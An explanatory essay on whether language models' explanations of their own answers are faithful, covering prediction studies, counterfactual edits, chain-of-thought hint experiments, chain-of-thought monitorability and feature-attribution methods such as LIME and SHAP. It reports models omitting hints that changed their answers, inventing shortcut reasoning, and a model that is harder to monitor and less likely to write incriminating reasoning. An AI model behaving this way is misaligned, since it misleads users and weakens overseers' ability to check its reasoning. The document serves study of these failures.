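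The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except in the dilemmas, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. When researchers alter one feature at a time automatically, they can create impossible cases, such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later.

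All 18 models had a positive gain overall, from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 per cent for Gemma. Weaker observers benefited most. Qwen3-32B's predictions improved from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash's improved from 79.4 to 84.2. These averages don't isolate reasons given after an answer, because the order of answer and explanation was varied at random.

Any sensible explanation might have helped observers predict the model's answers. Without one, they too often expected the model to change its answer when it didn't, and firm reasons may have persuaded them that it would keep its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but not by much. The gain for the GPT-5 family was 35.9 per cent with its own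 explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models', compared with 35.0 and 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3.

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access. It is at least evidence that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a badly paid woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, and Sonnet stressed the low pay for someone of her age and education. In the second case, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation of the first, and wrongly from the other model's explanation.

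Still, other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this, since they argue that a person explaining her own choice relies mostly on the same ideas about what is plausible as an onlooker would.

Averages also hide the explanations that misled all five observers, which Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading". Among the ten models for which they give figures, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4 and GPT-5.2 at 7.7. The driverless car whose choice changed with the sex of the victims was one of these cases, because an observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted no change.

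Of the seven datasets, the dilemmas had the lowest average gain, at 6.0 per cent, and diabetes had the highest, at 42.8 per cent. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was minus 30.4 per cent, so its explanations hurt more than they helped.

Other explanations omitted factors that may have affected the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who was an executive and had never married earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and it called her occupation the dominant factor. It predicted that an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced did not earn that much. The first explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women at some length, but it did not discuss race or marital status. This pair doesn't show whether race or marital status changed the prediction. Across the income data, changing race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common.

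Some of the shortfall is due to chance, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8 per cent. The actual gain was 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

The model's stated confidence may not show the doctor when a diagnosis is likely to be wrong. Answers were right 57 per cent of the time when the models stated high confidence and 68 per cent when they stated low confidence, which they seldom did. Observers did gain more accuracy from explanations given with high confidence (11.9 points) than from those given with low confidence (4.5 points). On the heart disease records, the models were right only 48 to 61 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. The doctor could therefore have a fairly accurate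 account of how the model treats such patients and still have little reason to believe its diagnosis.

### Changing the input to change the answer

She could ask what would have had to be different for the model to answer differently, instead of asking why it answered as it did. The reply is a counterfactual, which she can test by giving the model the altered description in a new conversation.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models. Each model classified a text, tried to edit it as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and then classified the edited version. The tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive or negative and whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers turned sampling off, so random draws played no part. They counted an edit as faithful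 if the model's answer changed.

Larger models did far better. These are the flip rates when each model made its edit in a new conversation:

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion weights | 94% | 94% |

Across all the conditions, each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. The increase was uneven, and on film reviews Llama had already made most of its improvement by 8 billion parameters (80 per cent).

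A flip is rather weak evidence of self-knowledge, though. In the researchers' example, a model changes "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable" in a film review. That would flip almost any competent reader's verdict, so a model can succeed by understanding film reviews, without knowing anything particular about itself. Finding the smallest change that flips its own answer would be a harder test. The edits stayed close to the originals, but Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim they were the smallest possible.

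How the researchers asked also mattered. Keeping the classification and the edit in one conversation gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 comparisons. In another version, the model first listed the words it said had led to its answer and then changed only those. These edits were usually smaller and closer to the passages human readers had marked as important, but did not reliably flip the answer more often. Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that the prompt's structure shaped these explanations more than the model's decision did. A developer who chose a prompt by how reasonable its explanations looked could easily choose the wrong one.

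Results on other tasks are less favourable. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Their explanations were fluent and took little computation to produce, but were only weakly faithful, and a model's scores for parts of the records often disagreed with the counterfactual it proposed. Faithfulness sometimes fell further when the answer was wrong, which is when a user most needs it. An early study, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023), had ChatGPT score the words in short reviews by their influence on its answer. According to Randl and colleagues, neither ChatGPT nor two established outside methods did clearly better than the others, and the three often disagreed.

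### Training a model to admit an influence

Developers could also train models to explain themselves better. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They added a cue to a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he wants to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, the model answers that he wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly", because that word changed the answer. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should have left the word out.

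The researchers used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The model wrote each explanation after its answer, as in the doctor's case. An explanation scored 1 if it mentioned a cue that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Some cues were random words, and others were opinions, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A.

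The measure of success was the correlation between whether a cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always mentions the cue, or never does, scores 0. If 50 out of 100 cues changed the answer, and a model mentions 40 of those and 8 of the others, it scores about 0.64.

Both models started near zero, which is striking for Qwen3-8B because its explanations had delivered 29 per cent of the possible improvement in the tests by Mayne and colleagues. The most likely explanation is the one Nisbett and Wilson gave for people. Low pay is a plausible reason for leaving a job, so a model that lists plausible reasons will often name it, whether or not it has any access to its own workings. Such a model is unlikely to name a stray adverb or a teacher's opinion, because people don't offer these as reasons.

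After training, Llama scored 0.54 for random words and 0.66 for opinions, while Qwen scored 0.40 and 0.61. The models also did well on some kinds of questions they had not trained on. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. These models learned to detect influential cues, but when explaining an answer, they still failed to mention the cues and often wrote that the word had made no difference. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

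The researchers used each model's answers before training to decide which cues mattered, but did not measure how much the model's answers changed afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changed decisions rather than more honest explanations. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they left out the cue, so a reader may learn less about what else influenced the answer.

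Training on one kind of cue mostly did not carry over to the other. Llama, trained on random words, scored 0.18 on opinions, but the researchers found no similar effect for Qwen or when they trained on opinions and tested on random words. This limits how much such training can help the doctor, because developers can only reward a model for admitting influences they have thought to test.

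## Reasoning written before the answer

The doctor can also have the model reason before it answers. The model then writes a chain of thought about the patient and computes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" with the whole chain in its input. Unlike a reason given after the answer, a sentence in the chain can change the answer, so it may be a cause of the answer as well as a report on it.

But the patient's description can still affect the answer without passing through the chain of thought. The model draws a chain c from P(c | x), where x is the prompt, and then draws an answer y from P(y | x, c), which also depends on x. The chain might discuss the flat ST segment at length and never mention the patient's sex, even if his sex determined the answer.

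### Slipping the model an answer

Researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions in April 2025. They gave two models multiple-choice exam questions, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted option, they took the hint to be a cause of its answer and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that admitted it, so the omissions were not simply due to a lack of space. When reinforcement learning made models rely more on such hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

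Their developers have since replaced both models, and newer figures are mostly higher. Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, in his own wording. On average, the chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, Young found no consistent link between the length of the chains and how often they acknowledged hints.

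| Kind of hint | What the model read | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier answer | In a previous conversation, it chose C | 36% |
| An expert's opinion | A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 54% |
| Metadata | A tag labelled as the answer key contains C | 70% |
| The grading system | The automatic grader expects C | 78% |
| A stolen answer key | Unauthorized access to the key showed that the answer is C | 79% |

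The sixth kind of hint was a visual pattern in which the hinted answer always came first. It changed too few answers for Young to include it in this comparison.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young puts the difference down to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. The standard matters because a chain can mention the professor without admitting that his opinion decided the answer. When Young searched the chains for words such as "professor" and had a panel of models judge only the rest, the average rose to 82.6 per cent, and Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3 to 98.9.

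A model whose answers vary between two options may switch to the hinted one by chance, so a switch doesn't prove that the hint caused it. *CRoS* (2026) makes a chance switch less likely by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and then hinting at a wrong answer. The model would rarely give that particular wrong answer by chance.

The final reply that the doctor sees may reveal less than the chain. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though a reply is normally a summary and leaves out a lot. Many users never see the full chain. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid the chains of its first reasoning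 model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to train them to look good.

### Incomplete or untrue?

Leaving out a cause doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse omission with falsehood. A network's computation involves a great many numbers at once, so any readable account must omit most of it. The paper also presents evidence that a chain of thought can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

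To measure this, they separate the two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. They first add the hint to the prompt but keep the chain that the model wrote without it. Then they remove the hint and put in the chain that the model wrote under its influence:

direct effect = P(h | x_hint, c) − P(h | x, c)

indirect effect = P(h | x, c_hint) − P(h | x, c)

Here h is the hinted answer, and the effects are averages over many questions. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10 per cent with the original prompt and chain. If adding the hint alone raises this to 40 per cent, the direct effect is 30 points. If swapping the chain alone raises it from 10 to 30 per cent, the indirect effect is 20 points.

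When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models. Most of the effect was generally direct when the hint was a metadata tag, but most of it went through the chain when the hint was a black square marking the suggested option. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model trained to reason, the chain made the model less likely to choose the answer suggested by the metadata. The automatic judge that sorted the chains recognized only 31 per cent of those that mentioned a hint, so some of the chains it classed as silent probably did mention one.

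Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 chains for each question. The chance that at least one chain in 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 per cent for two Llama models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise from one chain to 16 as a sign that the single chains were merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13 per cent of its chains would also reach 89 per cent in 16 tries (1 − 0.87^16). They accept that this measure cannot settle the question for an individual answer, and note that the other two kinds of hint produced almost no rise in the small models.

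They are right that a chain's silence about a hint does not show that its written steps had no effect on the answer. But this is little help to the doctor, who reads one chain. Suppose a senior colleague's note in the file tipped the model towards "Yes" and led it to write an argument about blood flow. That argument may have helped produce the answer, as in the chains that resampling showed were gradually nudged, but she still wouldn't know that the note mattered.

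### Opposite questions, same answer

Hints are artificial, and a model might be more reliable when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using hints. They asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question in a separate conversation with the two things swapped.

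One question put to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model generated reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered "No". When the question was reversed, so that the right answer was "Yes", it generated reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered "No". Over 200 runs of each question, it answered "No" to the first 99 per cent of the time and to the second 63 per cent of the time. Each chain of reasoning looks reasonable by itself, but neither mentions that the order of the names made a difference.

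The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, collecting ten answers to every question. To count as unfaithful, a pair had to meet three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For the river and the salt flat it was 99 and 37 per cent, a difference of 62.
- Across all the questions of that type, the model leaned towards "Yes" or "No" by at least 5 points.
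- The question it did worse on had a correct answer that went against this lean.

GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself most often, on 13 per cent of question pairs. The rate was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These models are now old. Because the rates are shares of question pairs, they don't measure how likely any one explanation is to be false, and the strict conditions exclude milder contradictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often when it had room for 64,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,024, because it invented grounds for answering some questions that it had declined for lack of information under the smaller limit.

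Arcuschin and colleagues take seriously a more innocent explanation, that a change of wording may make a model recall different facts. If it recalls the wrong release date for a film and reasons correctly from it, its written reasoning is mistaken but faithful. This could account for many of the contradictory pairs, since in the typical model about half of them involved changed facts and no change of argument. Faulty recall cannot explain another 18 per cent, in which the model kept its facts but switched its argument, as Gemini did. They also found that the network's internal state partly encoded the lean towards "Yes" or "No" before the reasoning began.

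The researchers found a different fault in mathematics. One problem from the Putnam, a hard American university competition, is to find the positive whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one combination for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but its written reasoning contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid.

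They call this an unfaithful illogical shortcut. In all three pairs of models they compared, it was less common in the model trained to reason at length. Some shortcuts also appeared on a Putnam exam released after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers don't explain all of them. A student who checked only whether n = 1 was right would mistake the chain for a proof, although its steps don't support its conclusion.

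### What the text has to carry

Copying a professor's answer or comparing two places takes so little computation that a model can do it without writing anything down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that for harder tasks, some of the computation has to pass through the written reasoning.

A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. Later tokens can draw on what the layers computed for earlier ones, but a higher layer's result can reach a lower layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and that a model has 100 layers that each perform one step. The model must then write down at least nine intermediate results to finish the task.

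For such a task, the chain of thought serves as working memory, so its tokens must carry information. Korbak and colleagues caution that a model could still, in principle, use words in a way that people cannot read, and that other relevant reasoning may stay inside the network. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning but don't have to.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) argues that a chain of thought is not in itself an explanation. It describes a model that, while working out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle, wrongly writes that the longest side is 16, then a few lines later adds the correct length, 13, to the other two sides without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. The sum is easy enough that the model evidently didn't need those steps.

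They set three conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must be sound, they must make a difference to the conclusion, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. To test the second condition, they propose replacing a statement with its opposite and counting the statement as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. That goes too far, because a patient may have two findings that each justify the diagnosis, and denying one would leave the answer unchanged even though that finding is a good reason for it. The hint experiments show models failing the third condition. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

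The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues mainly want to catch a model planning something harmful, and an incomplete record can be enough for that if it includes the incriminating part. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* adapts the hint experiment to this purpose. Researchers change something in a model's surroundings, and a monitor has to work out from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. The doctor, however, needs an account of one particular decision, which is what Barez and colleagues ask for. The necessity argument is also unlikely to help her, since a model can probably get from a few findings to "Yes" or "No" without writing anything in between.

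### Reasoning that never becomes text

The necessity argument depends on how much a model can compute between one token and the next. A looped transformer can compute more because it passes each token through the same block of layers several times before producing the next one. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses its 22 layers twice and so works roughly like a model with 44.

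In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model this way. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless", and that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

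The online analysis *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the invented example, doubling the depth to 200 steps would cut the intermediate results that the model has to write down from nine to four. Raschka regards the alarm about looping as hype, because looping only reuses layers, and a model with twice as many separate layers would leave just as much of its reasoning unwritten. That argument is fair for Astra's present depth, but extra loops may be easier to add than extra layers. One small research model trained with up to 32 loops could run with 64, although other looped models do worse with more loops than they were trained with.

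OpenAI's own documents give better grounds for concern than the looping does. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought is "progressively diminishing" and lists three causes, none of which is looping. The first is that reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. The second is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. The third is that models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning, so fewer tasks force them to write it.

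This would leave the doctor with an incomplete explanation. A model might weigh the flat ST segment against the normal blood pressure entirely within its layers and then write "on balance, heart disease is likely". That sentence could be a cause of the "Yes" after it, and resampling could confirm this, but the text wouldn't show how the model weighed the two findings. She could still change the ST segment and see whether the answer changed, but someone would have to examine the network itself to find out how the model weighed the findings.

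## Scoring the inputs: feature attribution and minimal sufficient reasons

Engineers can learn much about how a model weighs the findings without examining its internals. They vary the patient's description, record how the output changes, and score each finding. Researchers call this feature attribution, where a feature is any part of the input, such as the patient's sex or a word in the prompt. The scores don't rely on anything the model writes about itself.

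In a simple invented example, a program outputs 1, for heart disease, if the patient either is a man with a flat ST segment or has angina during exercise. Otherwise it outputs 0. If A stands for a flat ST segment, B for male sex and C for exercise angina, the rule is (A and B) or C. The doctor's patient has A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, so the program outputs 1. We assume that each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others.

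### A simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME, which Marco Túlio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs:

g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_i

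Here z_i is 1 if a copy keeps the original value of feature i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME's scores are the numbers w_i that minimize the weighted squared error.

The scores depend on which patients count as close to the original. Suppose LIME uses only the original patient and the three copies that differ from him in one finding. Changing the ST segment or the sex turns the output to 0, and adding angina leaves it at 1, so A, B and C score 1, 1 and 0. If LIME instead gives all eight possible patients equal weight, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and −3/4. The absence of angina goes from irrelevant to most important, although the program and the patient are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method has to define importance through assumptions, and that anyone who publishes scores should state those assumptions.

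### Averaging over every order

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the output for this patient and the average output.

Someone who knows nothing about a patient should expect an output of 5/8, because five of the eight possible patients get a 1. Now reveal the findings one at a time and credit each with the change in the expected output. If the first thing revealed is that he has no angina, the expectation drops to 1/4, since only a quarter of such patients are men with a flat ST segment. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all the orders:

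| Order of revealing | A (flat ST segment) | B (male) | C (no angina) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1/8 | +1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +1/8 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| B, A, C | +1/4 | +1/8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | +1/2 | +1/8 | −1/4 |
| C, A, B | +1/4 | +1/2 | −3/8 |
| C, B, A | +1/2 | +1/4 | −3/8 |
| Average | +7/24 | +7/24 | −5/24 |

The averages add up to 3/8, which is the gap between 5/8 and 1. The general formula for the score of feature i is

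φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, n is the number of features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

When features are correlated, different ways of computing v(S) can give different scores. Suppose a model ignores sex, but men in the data have flat ST segments more often than women. One version of SHAP fills in a male patient's unknown ST segment from patients in general, and sex scores zero. Another fills it in from male patients only, and sex may get a nonzero score because it helps to predict the ST segment, which the model does use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that only the first version guarantees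 a zero for a feature the model never uses. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know which version produced the scores.

### Two runs, two explanations

Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, and no known method computes exact Shapley values quickly for every kind of model. SHAP's general-purpose tools therefore try a sample of the subsets and fill in the missing features from a sample of past cases. LIME also normally generates its altered copies of the input at random. As a result, either method can explain the same output differently each time it is run, even if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

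Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of Alice, whose loan application a model rejects with high confidence. SHAP attributes the rejection mainly to the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run on the same model and application attributes it to her savings, checking account and credit history, so Alice would not know what to fix before applying again.

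Alice is a hand-picked case, but the researchers found widespread instability across four datasets and several kinds of model. They filled in missing features from 100 past cases, the number SHAP's own tutorials commonly use. Larger samples can make the scores steadier but take longer to compute. Even with 100 cases, a single run scoring 9,000 loan applicants took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics chip. Fixing the random seed would make Alice's explanation repeatable but no less arbitrary.

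### The findings that settle the answer

A different approach looks for a minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are, and from which nobody can remove a value without losing that guarantee. In symbols, a set S of features is sufficient for the output f(v) on input v if

for every input x: if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v)

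For the doctor's patient, A and B together are sufficient, since any man with a flat ST segment gets a 1. Neither is sufficient alone or with C = 0, because the output still depends on the other. So {A, B} is the only minimal sufficient reason, and it doesn't include the absence of angina, even though SHAP gave that absence a score of −5/24.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, regard such scores as a fundamental flaw. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason, and they think an irrelevant feature should score zero. They checked every rule with four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same output. In 99.67 per cent of these rules, an irrelevant feature got a nonzero score for at least one input. In 61.72 per cent, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, ignoring plus and minus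 signs. The second figure makes the problem sound more common than it is, because it counts a rule even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. By their own counts, the problem affects about 10 per cent of all inputs.

The obvious reply is that the two methods answer different questions. A minimal sufficient reason identifies findings that guaranteed the output, while SHAP measures how far each finding moved the output from the average. Angina alone would have been enough for a diagnosis, so its absence ruled out one way of getting a 1, and the negative score reflects this. *We need to explain our explanations* similarly argues that SHAP's own variants can all be valid and still answer different questions.

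In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) reject this reply. They say they would be mystified if anyone could give the scores a meaning that did not mislead people, given that the largest score may go to a feature that can neither secure nor overturn the output. They also quote earlier advocates of Shapley values, who promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would score zero. That promise is ambiguous. The mathematics guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes the output for any input, and angina changes it for other patients.

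One of their own examples, a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, supports the reply. The tree has nine inputs, which allow 768 possible patients. For 151 of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one. In one such case, the second-largest score, −0.14, went to the absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), which was not part of any minimal sufficient reason. But in this tree, petechiae alone are enough to produce the output this patient received. So a doctor would not be misled by learning that their absence counted against that output.

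*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small model for which SHAP's scores are harder to defend. The model has two inputs, both equal to 1 in this case. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. So the first input alone determines the output here, but SHAP gives it a score of zero. Revealing it before the second input raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, and the second input gets all the credit.

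The reply explains where that zero comes from, but most people would still wrongly take it to mean that the first input made no difference. The critics are right that people are likely to misread the scores, but they go too far in denying that the scores have any useful meaning.

In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) have since proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient and 0 if they aren't. The patient's scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. This satisfies the critics' requirement, but the scores can never be negative, so the doctor would no longer learn that the absence of angina had counted against the diagnosis.

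### How far exact reasons scale

Finding a minimal sufficient reason is quick for decision trees and several other simple kinds of model. For a neural network, even checking whether a given set of values is sufficient can take far too long, because the definition covers every possible input. Létoffé and colleagues avoid this by checking only a sample of inputs. Computing their repaired scores took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds on average for ten tabular datasets. For images of handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels each, it took 48.9 seconds, compared with 281.3 for SHAP. Sampling also weakens the guarantee, since a reason that holds throughout the sample may fail on an input outside it.

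Létoffé and colleagues also compared the five top-ranked features under the old and repaired scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is fair for most datasets but not for the simplest.

Finding minimal sufficient reasons for a language model's output is far from feasible, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. The definition would also have to change, because a model that samples its answers has no fixed output. A sufficient reason could instead be a set of words that guarantees "Yes" stays the most likely token, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. But the rest of the prompt could contain an instruction to answer "No", so a sufficient set would probably have to include most of the prompt.

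### What the scores cannot tell

People often use scores to guess what would happen if an input changed. An applicant whose income scored positively may conclude that a higher income would help. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A model computes x_1 − x_2², and the case has x_1 = 16 and x_2 = 4, so raising x_2 a little lowers the output. If x_2 ranges evenly from 2 to 5 in the data, its Shapley value is −3, which correctly matches the direction of that effect. If x_2 ranges evenly from 2 to 8, its Shapley value is +12, and someone using the score this way would wrongly expect raising x_2 to raise the output, even though the model and the case are the same.

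*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

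The theorem concerns a feature that can vary continuously, such as blood pressure, and someone who wants to know how the output responds to it within some range around the patient's value. It assumes that the comparison data include values outside that range and that the model could be any of a wide class of functions, as a neural network of moderate size could. Under these conditions, no way of reading the score is guaranteed to beat guessing. Any test that uses only the score satisfies

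specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would achieve 0.5 for both.

The proof builds two models. Near the patient, higher blood pressure raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. Far from the patient, each model can take any shape, and changing its shape there can shift the average output enough to give blood pressure any score. Blood pressure can therefore have the same score in both models, so nobody could tell which model is which from the score alone.

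Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP meets its requirements, but meeting them doesn't help answer the question people want to ask. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply if, for example, the model is known to be linear.

To see whether attribution scores are more reliable for real models, Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. LIME and two methods that measure the slope of the output at the patient's own values could do better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing on images.

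Their remedy is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. The doctor can already do that with the ST segment.

### Scoring a prompt

For a language model, the features are usually words or passages of the prompt, and the quantity to explain is the probability of the output. The simplest method removes a passage and measures the change:

score of passage i = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without i)

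Here x is the prompt and y is the output. For an output of several tokens, log P is the sum of the logs of each token's probability, given the tokens before it. In the earlier example, "No", "Yes" and "Possibly" had logits of 2, 1 and 0. If deleting "flat ST segment" lowers the logit of "Yes" to 0, its probability falls from 0.24 to 0.11, and the phrase scores 0.83. This calculation uses the probabilities rather than a sampled answer, so it involves no random draw. LIME and SHAP work in the same way but remove several passages at once, so they can pick up combined effects.

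Scoring inputs by removing them has pitfalls. If the description mentions the flat ST segment twice, deleting either mention may change the output little, so each will score near zero. Deleting the ST segment result is also different from replacing it with a normal one, since the model may fill in the missing result. And if the model wrote a chain of thought first, the engineer has to decide whether to keep it. Keeping it measures only what Zaman and Srivastava call the direct effect. To measure the whole effect, the engineer has to sample many new chains.

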